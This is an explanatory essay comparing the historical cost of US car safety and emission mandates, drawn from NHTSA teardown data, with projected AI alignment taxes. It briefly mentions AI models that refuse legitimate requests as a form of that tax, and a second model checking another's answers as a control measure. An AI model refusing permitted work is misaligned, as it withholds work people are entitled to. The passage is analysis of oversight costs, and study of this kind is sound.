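# How the cost of past safety mandates compares with the projected cost of AI alignment

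## What a safety mandate costs and what an alignment tax is

A safety mandate is a government rule that requires every producer in an industry to meet a standard of safety or cleanliness, including producers whose customers would not have paid for it. In the United States, for example, the first Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards took effect on January 1, 1968, and carmakers have since fitted seat belts, airbags and stronger roofs under them. Some people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence hope for something similar. A safer AI system may cost more to build or run, or it may be less capable. Researchers call this penalty the alignment tax. Developers who compete with each other have reason to avoid it, but a government could in principle require all of them to accept it.

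Older industries come up regularly in this debate. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) draws lessons for AI regulation from the Industrial Revolution. The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions* (2023) holds up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit that helped shift responsibility for road deaths from drivers towards carmakers, as a model for the oversight of new technologies. The law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, starts from Volvo, which began fitting three-point seat belts as standard in 1959. American law did not demand belts in new cars until nine years later. (Arbel sees little political appetite for mandates and would rather governments rewarded safe AI through tax credits and purchasing.)

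Arbel also mentions that Ford sold seat belts in 1956 for a surcharge of $9. The price matters because the more a safety mandate and alignment differ in cost, the weaker the mandate is as a precedent. A government that can require a cheap belt may be unable to require a design that doubles the price of the product. Other factors also affect political feasibility. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats lost usefulness as one important predictor of it, though perhaps not the larger part. Still, if no past mandate cost nearly as much as alignment would, the seat belt is a weak argument that governments could mandate alignment.

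### The alignment tax

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described the alignment tax in a talk at the EA Global conference in San Francisco on August 29, 2019, and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI that is robustly trying to do what he wants and an AI that is competent. He defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", in a passage quoted in Wiktionary's *alignment tax*. His overview slide, posted in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), applies the tax only to alignment and treats competence and coping with AI's effects on society as separate problems. Christiano defined alignment narrowly, telling the interviewer Daniel Filan that an aligned AI is one that is "trying to do what you want it to do".

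In this comparison, the alignment tax is the extra cost of an AI system that does what its developers and users intend, relative to an equally capable system built without that aim. Some writers call it a safety tax. If the aligned system is less capable, the tax also includes what it would cost to close the gap.

Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax, which the reference entries on LessWrong and the EA Forum both summarise. One is to pay it, by persuading companies and governments to bear the extra cost or by coordinating them so that nobody gains by refusing. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align, until developers would pay willingly.

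A mandate is mainly a way to make every company bear the tax. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, argued that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear a significant tax unless someone enforces alignment standards on all of them. A technology-forcing rule might also lower the tax. It sets a standard that existing technology cannot meet at acceptable cost, which gives companies a reason to invent something cheaper. American car regulation is a weaker precedent for this than its reputation suggests. Congress created the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1966 largely to force new safety technology, but Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that since the agency returned to rulemaking after 1991, it has mostly required wider use of existing technology.

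LessWrong's entry describes two limiting cases for the size of the alignment tax. Under "No Tax", aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one and a mandate would change almost nothing. Under "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so a government can only choose between unaligned AI and no AI.

Vivek Hebbar, in a short post on the Alignment Forum, suggested using the term "alignment tax" when an aligned system needs between 1% and 100 times more computation and several developers are still competing. Hebbar would stop worrying about the tax if it were below 0.001%, and would say that nobody has solved alignment if an aligned system needed 2 to 25 orders of magnitude more computation (at least a hundredfold). Two people who both expect an alignment tax could therefore disagree by a factor of thousands about how much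 extra cost a government would have to impose.

### The forms it takes

An alignment tax can take several forms. Alignment can require staff time and extra training compute, for instance to train a finished model further on human judgements of its answers. Leike groups these two as a "development tax". Alignment can also require more computation when the model runs, either to produce each answer or to have a second model check it. Developers may have to accept a less capable model, including one that refuses legitimate requests. Alignment can also cause delay. A 2017 essay by Yudkowsky, included in the EA Forum's reading list, discusses the development time that alignment would add. Leike reported that alignment training took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and later took about three, and pointed out that a company loses sales with each day of waiting.

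Leike proposed converting lost capability into extra computation so that it can be compared with money. The tax is the percentage of additional computation the aligned model needs, when it runs, to match the unaligned model's performance. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one uses twice the computation, so its tax is 100%.

Leike's next example is a model that writes four answers on 10% of its tasks, which he wrote would carry a 40% tax. A reader's comment under *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* corrects the figure to 30%, because those tasks would have used some computation anyway. In general, a measure that multiplies the cost by k on a fraction f of the work adds f × (k − 1) to the total, so even an expensive measure adds little if it is used rarely enough. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes keeping very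 expensive, very safe AI agents for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe. Making 0.1% of actions a hundred times as expensive adds about 10% to the cost of the whole system. That is a large saving over using such agents for every action, if developers can tell in advance which actions are dangerous.

The conversion also fails near Max Tax, because no amount of extra computation restores an ability that alignment has completely removed. The tax can also be negative. Leike noted that alignment training sometimes raises test scores, and that most of OpenAI's customers preferred the aligned model to a plain one of similar size.

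Robin Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, objects that researchers use the term loosely, usually for a drop in test scores, and offers a geometric definition. Young treats a language model's working state, a long list of numbers, as a point in a space of many dimensions, and assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space and capabilities to others. Alignment training can move the state only a limited distance, B. Young's tax rate, τ, is the squared cosine of the angle between the safety direction and the space spanned by the capability directions. It runs from 0, where the two are perpendicular and safety can increase without changing capability, to 1, where any gain in safety reduces capability. A developer can gain at most B√(1 − τ) in safety without changing capability. At τ = 0.36, that is 80% of what the developer could gain by ignoring capability.

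Young then splits τ into a part that the training data determine and a part that shrinks as models grow, if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the model's dimensions. In that case, some of today's tax is an engineering problem that larger models will ease. But the result depends on the assumption about directions, and τ doesn't measure spending, so a τ of 0.5 doesn't mean that safety takes half the budget.

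Costs also differ in how long they last. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) contrasts problems that engineers solve once, after which applying the solution is cheap, with problems such as computer security, where defenders have to keep spending as the technology advances. Cotton-Barratt measures the tax as the ratio of safety spending to capability spending, which can change as the technology grows more powerful. In this model, the peak of the tax matters most. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% of capability spending should be fairly easy to coordinate on, while one that reaches 1,000 times capability spending would need very serious coordination. A sudden peak is probably harder to meet than a gradual one.

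### Markup and price share

Dollar amounts are a poor way to compare a car with an AI model, and in AI they quickly become outdated. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* gives the example of a bill with a $100 million threshold. As hardware gets cheaper, a model of a given complexity becomes less likely to reach that threshold and be covered by the bill. Ratios are better for comparing across industries and over time, and two are in use.

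The markup is the extra cost of safety divided by the cost of the product without the safety measure. The price share is the same extra cost divided by the full price. If the product costs C without the measure and safety adds mC, the full price is (1 + m)C, so a markup of m gives a price share of m/(1 + m). For a product that costs $100 without the measure, an extra $10 is a 10% markup and a price share of 10/110, or about 9%. If safety doubles the cost, the markup is 100% and the price share is 50%. If the safe version costs ten times as much, the extra cost is $900, the markup is 900% and the price share is 90%.

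The price share and the markup are nearly equal when the added cost is small, so confusing them does little harm. When the added cost is large, the price share rises much more slowly than the markup because it can never pass 100%. If the price share rises from 50% to 90%, it less than doubles, but the added cost grows ninefold. NHTSA reports price shares, while Leike and Cotton-Barratt both use markups, so comparing cars with AI requires converting one into the other.

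The percentage also depends on which cost it is measured against. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training a model and $400 million on running it. Doubling the training cost adds 20% to the total, while doubling the running cost adds 80%. Leike gives a more extreme example, in which AI systems do the research needed to align the next model. If that research would otherwise cost 1% of the new model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11% of that budget. Leike thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax might be acceptable for such work, but 10% might be prohibitive for a product whose customers can easily switch.

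The comparison uses three bands of markup: under 10%, 10 to 100%, and 100% or more. These bands come from no published source, and other cut-offs would be defensible. The lower cut-off is the level at which Leike thought competition might already start to matter. The upper one marks a substantial alignment tax, one that at least doubles the cost of reaching a given capability. As shares of the total price, the markups at these cut-offs are 9% and 50%.

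### One rule, all the rules, and what makers would have done anyway

"The cost of car safety rules" can mean several different sums. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons, 2024), a study for NHTSA, estimated the cost of the equipment linked to the federal standards. Frontal airbags came to about 1.4% of the average price of a new passenger car of model year 2019, and all the standards together came to 9.2%. Using the airbag as a precedent means using the smaller figure, but a comparison with the alignment tax needs both. The alignment tax covers everything that separates an aligned system from an unaligned one, so its scope resembles that of the total. But the total built up over 52 years, and imposing a substantial alignment tax on a single generation of AI models would be closer to passing one very expensive rule.

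Regulation did not cause all of that total, either. The attributable cost is the part of a safety feature's cost that arose because of a rule, excluding what makers already installed before the government proposed it. Simons's baseline is the last model year in production on the September 1 before NHTSA published its proposal. The share of cars that had the feature by then counts as voluntary in that year and every later one, and only the increase above that share counts as attributable. Both the total and the attributable cost exclude brakes, horns and other equipment that every car had by 1965.

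Counting only the cost attributable to a rule can change the estimate a good deal. Antilock brakes are the most expensive item on Simons's list, at $402 per car, but makers had been fitting them since 1986 and the relevant rule came two decades later, so Simons attributes only $93 to it. Frontal airbags cost $365, and Simons attributes all of it to the rule, because makers had fitted them only to small test fleets before the 1983 proposal. The split depends on a guess about what makers would have done without the rule. Even $93 is too high if antilock brakes would have kept spreading anyway, while the attributable figure is too low for any equipment that makers fitted early because they expected a rule.

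AI developers do some alignment work without being required to, because customers like the result. A law that required only that work would have an attributable cost near zero, and we would learn little from it about whether governments can make companies pay for something they would otherwise refuse. Attributable cost is the better measure for that question, even though the alignment tax is closer to total cost, since it counts the whole extra cost of alignment, including what developers pay willingly.

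The evidence on these costs varies in quality. In a teardown study, engineers take a product apart and price each part and each step of manufacture. NHTSA then multiplies the result by 1.51 to cover makers' fixed costs and dealers' margins. This works well for equipment that exists, but it leaves out what the equipment later costs the driver. In a separate report, NHTSA adds the cost of the fuel that the extra weight burns. Forecasts made before a rule takes effect record what officials expected, and Simons uses them when no contractor has done a teardown study for a standard. A performance penalty, meaning that buyers get a worse product, needs separate evidence, such as fuel consumption for a car or test scores for an AI model, though test scores cover only the tasks in the test. Compute overhead, the extra computation a safety measure needs as a percentage of what the model uses without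 it, is easier to convert into money, but only for measures that someone has built and run. Only projections exist for AI designs that nobody has built, and some of the widest, like Hebbar's 25 orders of magnitude, are ways of sorting opinions and are not based on measurements.

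## What required safety and emission equipment adds to the price of a car

Carmakers treat their costs as confidential, so NHTSA has to estimate for itself how much an airbag adds to the cost of a car. It has paid contractors for teardown studies since the late 1970s, and Simons combined several decades of these studies into one account of the costs for new cars and light trucks.

### How a teardown study works

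The contractor first chooses models that sell more than 50,000 a year and that together cover small and large vehicles, domestic and imported makes, and the main designs in use. If a rule changed a part that cars already had, the contractor buys versions of the part from before and after the rule, preferably for the same model, because only the difference between them is attributed to the rule. If a rule added something new, such as the third brake light of 1986, the contractor needs only the later version.

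Engineers then dismantle each assembly down to its smallest parts, including parts that the factory welded together. They weigh every part, identify its material and work out how the factory made it. The material cost is the weight of the part before machining times the price per pound, with an allowance for scrap. The labour cost is the minutes each operation takes times the wage per minute. The engineers also add the cost of electricity, handling and tools that wear out. The total is the variable cost, which the maker pays for each additional car.

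NHTSA converts variable cost to retail price with a multiplier of 1.51, which comes from company accounts. Over the long run, variable costs were about 74% of the sales revenue of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, so the wholesale price is about 1.36 times the variable cost. Dealers add about 11%, which raises the multiplier to 1.51.

This factor is an average for whole companies, and a maker may charge much more or less for a particular part. Earlier contractors mostly used factors between 1.40 and 1.64. Applying either end of that range to every item would only move the 2019 total for cars from 9.2% of the price to roughly 8.5% or 10%.

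Deciding which changes a rule caused takes more judgement. Makers redesigned some models in the year the first roof-strength standard took effect, and the contractor's estimate included purely stylistic changes. A better comparison uses only models that makers had not otherwise redesigned. Some samples are also small. One study of side-impact protection in two-door cars covered only two imported models.

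Finally, Simons multiplies the cost of each item by the share of new cars that had it. In 1999, padding to protect heads from the upper interior cost $20.04 per equipped car. About a fifth of new cars had it, so it added $4.11 to the average new car. By 2019 every new car had the padding, and its cost had fallen to $12.35 because cumulative output had grown.

### The total for a 2019 car

The average passenger car sold for $26,385 in 2019. Equipment linked to the federal standards accounted for $2,428 of that, or 9.2%, and added 10.1% to the price of the rest of the car. Simons attributes $1,604 of the equipment cost, about 6% of the car's price, to the rules and counts the other $824 as voluntary.

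The share is smaller for light trucks, which include pickups, SUVs and minivans. Their equipment cost $2,269, or 5.9% of an average price of $38,207, and the attributable part was 3.6%. The dollar amounts are close because trucks and cars carry mostly the same equipment. One exception is the $145 of extra structure and padding that cars needed to pass the side-impact crash test, which trucks passed without changes. Light trucks outsold cars by more than two to one in 2019, so the share for all new vehicles was about 6.6%.

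Buyers of cheap cars spend a larger share of the price on required equipment. If a car sold for $16,000 and carried the average car's $2,428 of equipment, that equipment would make up 15% of the price.

The most expensive items on the average 2019 car were these, with two cheaper ones for comparison:

| Equipment | Cost per average car (2019 dollars) | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | $401.94 | 1.5% |
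| Frontal airbags | $364.90 | 1.4% |
| Side airbags and window curtains | $273.71 | 1.0% |
| Seat belts, all seats | $205.54 | 0.8% |
| Tyre pressure monitoring | $155.62 | 0.6% |
| Structure and padding for the side-impact crash test | $145.40 | 0.6% |
| Rear-view cameras | $122.52 | 0.5% |
| Electronic stability control | $103.21 | 0.4% |
| Stronger roof (later upgrade) | $102.61 | 0.4% |
| Front head restraints | $49.43 | 0.2% |
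| Anchors for child seats | $5.72 | 0.02% |
| All equipment linked to the standards | $2,427.97 | 9.2% |

No single item makes up as much as 2% of a car's price. Stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, depends on the antilock system, and the two together make up 1.9%.

The order changes if only costs attributable to the mandates are counted. Frontal airbags are then clearly the most expensive item, because most of the spending on antilock brakes was voluntary. Side airbags follow at $200, tyre pressure monitoring at $152 and the side-impact structure at $128. Seat belts drop to $80, partly because makers added tensioners and load limiters that Simons counts as voluntary.

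The true share is probably somewhat above 9.2%, because the total leaves some things out. It omits the work makers have done to strengthen the car's frame to pass frontal crash tests. They also changed the frame to save fuel and cut costs, and NHTSA has not tried to separate the reasons. The frame could be the largest omission, and nobody has a good estimate of its cost. Simons also excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-departure warnings, because NHTSA had not proposed rules for them by January 2021.

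### How the total grew

The standards built up slowly. In Simons's figures, the equipment on an average 1968 car cost $352 in 2019 dollars. It included padded instrument panels, lap belts and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. The table compares later totals with the average price paid for a car in the same year.

| Year | Safety equipment (2019 dollars) | Average car price (2019 dollars) | Share of price | Attributable share |
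|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $449 | $18,360 | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 1980 | $570 | $20,130 | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 1990 | $912 | $26,547 | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 2000 | $1,632 | $30,284 | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| 2010 | $2,270 | $29,104 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| 2019 | $2,428 | $26,385 | 9.2% | 6.1% |

The cost fell slightly between 1976 and 1985, when there were no major new standards and makers learned to produce the existing equipment more cheaply. It more than doubled from $708 in 1989 to $1,548 in 1995, as frontal airbags and antilock brakes spread. Tyre pressure monitoring, side airbags and stability control account for most of the next large increase, between 2006 and 2010.

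The equipment's share of a car's price has risen recently partly because car prices fell. The average price of a passenger car, adjusted for inflation, peaked in 1999 and then declined. If the average price had stayed at its 2000 level, the 2019 equipment would have made up 8.0% of it.

A precedent for a sudden, expensive mandate would show up more clearly in the annual changes than in the total. The largest annual increase was about $230, in 1994, and some of that was voluntary. The largest annual increase in cost attributable to the mandates was $185, in 2008. Both were under 1% of the price of a car at the time. NHTSA kept the increases small partly by phasing rules in. For example, it required 25% of a maker's output to comply in the first year and 50% in the second, so that makers didn't have to redesign every model at once.

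### Emission controls

Simons's study covers only safety equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets separate rules for pollution controls, which in 1981 cost at least twice as much as all the safety equipment in Simons's total.

A car without emission controls emitted about 8.7 grams of unburned hydrocarbons and 90 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. Federal limits cut these to 1.5 and 15 grams for 1975 models, and to 0.41 and 3.4 grams by 1981. The 1981 rules also limited nitrogen oxides to 1 gram per mile, compared with 3.4 grams from a car without controls.

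Most carmakers met the 1975 emission limits with a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that uses precious metals such as platinum to turn pollutants into less harmful gases. The first type, the oxidation catalyst, removed hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. By 1981 most carmakers had switched to the three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides but needs electronics to control the mixture of air and fuel precisely.

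*Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) collects the available estimates of what emission controls cost. California's air regulator commissioned the study while preparing to limit greenhouse gases from cars. For 1981 models, the estimates for the whole emission control system range from about $875 to $1,350 per car in 2002 dollars. Estimates for the catalytic converter alone are scarce, and its cost varies with the price of platinum.

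Emission controls made up about 6 to 9% of the price of a 1981 car, which averaged roughly $14,800 in 2002 dollars. That average is estimated from Simons's 1980 price of $7,574, or about $14,500 in 2002 dollars, and from U.S. Department of Energy figures, which imply that the price after inflation rose about 2% the next year. The estimate uses the same inflation index as Simons. Consumer prices rose faster over those years, and using them instead would lower that range by about a percentage point. Adding Simons's figure for safety equipment in 1981, $411 in 2002 dollars, brings the total to between 9 and 12%.

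The Department of Energy's own figure for safety and emission equipment is much higher, at $3,865 of the price of a $21,374 car in 1981, or 18%. But the department's series rises by almost exactly $244 every year from 1967 to 1977, which suggests that someone filled in the years between two estimates. The series may also leave out later falls in the cost of old equipment, as the industry yearbook's figure for 2001 does.

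Emission costs also rose more abruptly than safety costs. The Davis team, led by Daniel Sperling, wrote in Access Magazine that the cost per car jumped by $300 to $500 in a single year in 1975 and again in 1980–81. If those are 2002 dollars, like the team's other emission costs, each jump was about 2 to 3.5% of the price of a car. The largest one-year increase in Simons's safety series was $166 in 2002 dollars. Electronics explain much of the second jump in emission costs. In 1981, consumer spending on emission equipment other than catalysts rose 51%, while spending on catalysts rose 18%.

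Chen and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues that found the emission parts of 1990 models cost from $254 to $1,684 per car, depending on the maker, with European luxury cars at the top. Wang and colleagues put the average at $862, but that figure depends on how much of the cost of multipurpose equipment is assigned to emission control. They assigned only a quarter of the cost of fuel injection, because it also makes the engine run better. Counting only parts with no other purpose lowers the average to $627. The two averages are 4.5% and 3.3% of the average price of a 1990 car.

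Few buyers would have paid for most emission equipment by choice, since cleaner exhaust mainly benefits other people. To test how far exhaust standards were responsible for cleaner cars, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, compared California's limits with the federal ones, and also compared vehicle classes, model years and pollutants. Emissions per mile from new American vehicles have fallen more than 99% since the 1960s, and the researchers attribute between half and all of that decline to the standards. Most of the cost of the equipment is therefore probably due to the standards too, which makes emission controls a better test than antilock brakes of what a government can impose. The controls also had drawbacks that equipment prices don't include, such as effects on fuel use and on how the cars drove.

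### Two estimates for a 2001 car

Two widely cited estimates of the combined cost of safety and emission rules differ. Ward's Automotive Yearbook, an industry reference book, put the cost of all regulation at $4,020 for a 2001 car, or 19% of that year's average price of $21,600. The Davis team preferred an estimate of about $2,500, or roughly 12% of the average price, with $1,000 for emissions and less than $1,500 for safety.

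Much of the gap probably comes from how the yearbook's figure counts old equipment. The figure is based on government data, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual estimates of how much each model year's improvements added to car prices at the time. Chen and colleagues point out that adding up these estimates over decades overstates the total, because equipment gets cheaper after its introduction and the sum doesn't subtract the savings. The bureau's emission figures for 1981 to 1984 also include changes made to save fuel. The Davis team instead used studies of equipment costs, which accounted for the later declines.

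Simons's teardown data, which the Davis team didn't have, support the lower estimate. The safety equipment on a 2001 car costs $1,165 in 2001 dollars. Adding the team's $1,000 for emissions equipment gives about $2,165, or 10% of the car's price. For the yearbook's estimate to be right, safety equipment would have to cost about $3,000, more than two and a half times the teardown figure. Stronger frames could explain some of that difference but are unlikely to explain all of it.

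The Davis team also expressed the two estimates as shares of the increase in car prices since 1967, a third and a fifth. These shares are less reliable because they depend on how the 1967 price is adjusted for inflation. The team converted the average 1967 price of $3,200 into $9,120 in 2001 dollars, but consumer prices rose more than fivefold over that period, which would put theCPI-adjusted price at about $17,000. (The lower number probably comes from an index of new-car prices, which already removes improvements in quality.) With the higher starting price, cars became only about $4,600 more expensive, and regulation would account for between half and nearly all of the increase. The estimates as shares of the price itself don't depend on the inflation adjustment.

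In *Regulating Automobiles*, published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Haight and Thieme (2013) compared the yearbook's and the Davis team's estimates with a third by the economist Wayne Dunham. Dunham estimated that environmental rules added $1,400 and safety rules $900 to the price of a 1991 car, together 13.8% of the price. Haight and Thieme concluded that regulation raises car prices by 13.5 to 23.5%, which means it accounts for 12 to 19% of the final price.

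If emission controls still cost in 2019 what the Davis team estimated for 2001, adjusted for inflation, they would add about $1,400 to Simons's $2,428. The rough total would be 14.5% of the price of an average car, or a markup of 17%. The EPA tightened its limits after 2001, so the real figure could be higher, but emission controls would have to cost several times as much as in 2001 to bring the total near a 100% markup.

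### What buyers actually paid

NHTSA's dollar amounts are estimates of what a carmaker would have to charge to cover its costs. Actual sticker prices may not have risen by that much, and the Davis team had trouble finding any effect on prices.

The team looked at 1975 and 1979–81 because emission costs rose most sharply then. Over both periods, average car prices rose by considerably more than emission costs, so the rules could explain only part of the increase. In other years, prices and emission costs moved in opposite directions. Prices also diverged between types of car that had to meet the same limits. From 1979 to 1980, the average price of a subcompact rose by $465 while that of a midsize car fell by more than $2,000 (in 2002 dollars). The team found only a minor effect on sales.

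Regulation may have raised car prices even if researchers can't detect the effect. Oil shocks, recessions and new fuel-economy standards affected the industry in the same years, and interest rates on car loans reached almost 18% in 1982. Together these could easily have hidden an increase of a few hundred dollars. Chen and colleagues cite a statistical model by Crandall and colleagues in which makers absorb the whole cost of new regulation in the first year and pass on about two thirds of it in the next. Crandall and colleagues thought that buyers might eventually pay all of it. Industry profits fell sharply in both periods and then recovered, which fits that pattern, though recessions would have had much the same effect.

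Carmakers can absorb a cost for a while because their prices have never been closely tied to costs. According to Davis and colleagues, Ford's Taurus sedan and full-sized pickup cost about the same to build, but Ford charged $5,000 more for the pickup. A fully equipped Lincoln Navigator earned as much as $15,000 in profit in 2000. With margins like these, a carmaker can recover the cost of catalytic converters through higher prices on its luxury models and keep its small cars cheap to attract first-time buyers.

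Carmakers also had ways to pass on costs without raising the list price. They turned standard features into paid options, used cheaper tyres and carpet, or dropped armrests. Longer loans made higher prices easier to bear. In 1974, 4% of buyers who borrowed took loans of 36 to 48 months, but by 1978 about 60% did. Comparing sticker prices would miss changes such as cheaper carpet, so the cost of the equipment is the better measure of the burden, even when the price doesn't change.

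Haight and Thieme also think that regulation has raised car prices only modestly, partly because cars last a long time. Buyers can put off replacing them when prices rise, which limits what carmakers can charge. But they argue that the dollar figures understate the harm, because some buyers choose an older car or a different type of vehicle to avoid the cost, and others give up driving. They think the burden falls hardest on people with low incomes, who might prefer to spend the money on something else.

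### The affordability dispute of 2026

This argument returned to Congress in January 2026, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on car safety and innovation at which affordability was a main theme. The average price of a new vehicle had passed $50,000 in 2025, and Jalopnik's *Here's How Much The Gap Between U.S. Income And Car Prices* gives a later figure of $51,974.

David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, responded to the hearing in *Sacrificing safety is not the way to make cars affordable* (Harkey, 2026). He wrote that "some people" call safety too expensive and want to stop developing or spreading new safety technology, but he didn't name them. He blames high prices on larger vehicles and convenience features. The Mazda 3, which has the institute's highest safety award, starts at $24,550. The most expensive version costs $36,740, and the extra $12,190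 buys things like more horsepower, a leather interior and a better sound system.

Before adjusting for inflation, that additional amount is about five times Simons's estimate for all the safety equipment on an average 2019 car. Harkey's example shows that buyers spend far more on comfort than on required safety equipment, but not what the basic Mazda would cost without that equipment. If Simons's average holds for a small car, the equipment is about a tenth of the price, which a buyer who can barely afford the car might notice.

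Harkey also cites NHTSA's estimate that the safety standards cost American consumers $38 billion in 2019. Multiplying Simons's costs per vehicle by that year's sales gives the same total. NHTSA values the benefits at many times this cost.

The National Consumers League's *Sticker Shock* (2026), published in February by an advocacy group that defends the standards, tries to divide up the price increase since 2002. Average spending on a new vehicle rose by $23,350. The League attributes only $629 of that, or 2.7%, to safety standards that first took effect between 2002 and 2019. It assigns much larger shares to other causes:

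- 34% to carmakers' margins and production costs
- 25% to buyers choosing more expensive versions
- 17% to the shift from cars to light trucks
- 13% to other equipment, including comfort features, fuel economy and safety rules that took effect after 2019
- 8% to dealers' margins

The $629 is believable because it is close to the increase in attributable cost that Simons reports over the same years, $718 for cars and $633 for light trucks in 2019 dollars. The 2.7% is less informative because most of the $23,350 is inflation. The League's figure for the increase after inflation is about $4,500, and $629 is roughly 14% of that. Neither percentage includes the cost of the airbags, belts and emission controls that earlier rules had put into every car by 2002.

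## Performance lost to the first car emission rules

Emission controls made 1973 cars burn more fuel and often run less smoothly. NHTSA's method of pricing parts can't measure these losses, which are the closest historical match to an AI model becoming less capable when its developer makes it safer.

### How the controls weakened the engine

Before catalytic converters arrived in 1975, carmakers met the federal limits mainly by changing how the engine burned its fuel. They retarded the ignition, firing the spark later than the moment that gives the most power. Late burning lowers the peak temperature in the cylinder, so less nitrogen oxide forms. It also makes the exhaust hotter, which burns off some leftover hydrocarbons, but less of the fuel's energy pushes the piston.

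Carmakers also lowered the compression ratio, which is how much the piston squeezes the mixture of air and fuel before it burns. Lower compression reduces nitrogen oxides and lets an engine run on low-octane unleaded petrol, which catalysts would soon require, but it worsens fuel economy and acceleration. The average ratio in American cars fell from 9.5 in 1969 to an estimated 8.2 in 1973, according to *The Gasoline Crisis*, an article in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet.

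Most 1973 models added exhaust recirculation, which pipes some of the exhaust back into the engine to dilute the fresh fuel-air mixture so it burns cooler. According to *Potential of Spark-Ignition Internal-Combustion Engines Passing Emission Certification for 1975 and 1976*, by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, the engine loses power and tolerates less variation in its mixture before it runs roughly. Makers compensated with a richer mixture, which uses more fuel. Systems planned for 1975 recirculated about 10% of the exhaust. The committee warned that recirculating 20% or more would waste a lot of fuel and make cars drive badly enough to be a safety hazard.

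The quality at stake was drivability, the engineers' term for whether a car starts easily from cold, idles evenly and accelerates without hesitating or stalling. Little of this appears in published specifications. Chen and colleagues found that early regulation barely changed the horsepower of smaller cars, perhaps because makers gave them larger engines, but that larger cars lost more horsepower.

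### How much more fuel the cars burned

*The Incidence of the Costs of Controlling Automotive Air Pollution* (Freeman, 1977) reports that in 1972 the EPA expected the emission limits planned for 1975 and 1976 to raise fuel use by about 15% over 1970 models, which means about 13% fewer miles per gallon. The EPA also expected the equipment to add $200 to $300 to the cost of a car.

Such a figure is hard to check against the cars of the time because they were also getting heavier. LaPointe (1973), in *Factors Affecting Vehicle Fuel Economy*, compared typical cars on a city and suburban route that Ford used for testing. The 1973 car got 22% fewer miles per gallon than the 1967 car. LaPointe attributed 60% of the decline to emission controls and the rest to added weight and larger engines. Emission controls therefore accounted for about 13 percentage points, equivalent to 15% more fuel. Their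 share could be higher, since carmakers enlarged some engines to replace power lost to the controls. However, carmakers were citing lost fuel economy to argue against tighter limits, so Ford had an interest in a high number. MacDonald (1973), in *Fuel Consumption Trends in Today's Vehicles*, attributed more of the loss to weight.

Cantwell, Kinnear and Russell (1975), in *The Effect of Emission Standards and Gasoline Quality on Fuel Consumption*, combined tests of 50 cars with earlier data. They found that fuel economy fell 14% from 1967 to 1974 and that makers recovered about half of the loss in 1975. Lawrence White's estimates, which Gordon (1990), in *New and Used Automobiles*, reproduces, have a similar pattern but a smaller peak. They give the extra distance a car would have gone on a gallon without emission controls:

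| Model years | Fuel economy penalty |
|---|---|
| 1971–72 | none |
| 1973–74 | 8% |
| 1975–76 | 1% |
| 1977–79 | 3% |
| 1980 | 6% |
| 1981–84 | 7% |

Statistical studies that adjust for weight and other features agree less well. Gray, Freeman and colleagues analysed records for 20,728 cars in *Fuel Economy Trends in Passenger Car Fleets* (1979) and found that fuel economy dropped around 1973 and rose in 1975–77. Cars built to California's stricter limits also did worse than those built to the federal limits. But the economist James Wilcox's index of fuel economy, which Gordon prefers, rose 24% between 1971 and 1974. Wilcox used fuel economy at constant speed and adjusted for acceleration as well as weight. If he is right, engines were improving quickly in those years and emission controls offset part of the gain.

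Testing the same car with and without its emission controls avoids the problem of weight. Fleming and Campbell (1977), in *An Investigation of Fuel Economy Potential of Six 1976-Model Vehicles*, did this with 18 cars at a government laboratory in Bartlesville, Oklahoma. They first tested each car as the manufacturer had adjusted it. Then they removed or disabled the emission equipment, retuned the engine for the best fuel economy that still gave acceptable drivability, and tested the car again. Fuel economy improved by 8.6% on average, from 4.3% for the Dodge Dart to 14.1% for the Chevrolet Nova. An earlier report, Bartlesville Energy Research Center's *Investigation of the fuel economy potential of three late-model automobiles*, reported gains of 11 to 40%, depending on the control system and the driving pattern.

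White's figure for 1976 models is only 1%, probably because the baseline is different. The series starts from zero in 1971, so it may compare a 1976 car with earlier models. Fleming and Campbell compared the car with what its own engine could do, which is closer to the baseline used for the alignment tax. A product can be better than last year's and still perform worse than it would without the mandate. Even the 8.6% figure leaves out some of the loss, because retuning an engine doesn't restore its compression ratio.

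The fuel penalty was modest in money terms. Gordon cites a government estimate that petrol for a 1972 car held for four years cost 31% of the car's capital cost, in present value. At that ratio, an 8% increase in fuel use equals about 2.5% of the capital cost, and the EPA's figure of 15% equals a little under 5%. Higher petrol prices had raised the ratio to 42% for 1981 models, so White's 7% penalty equals nearly 3% of the capital cost.

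### How catalysts and electronics recovered performance

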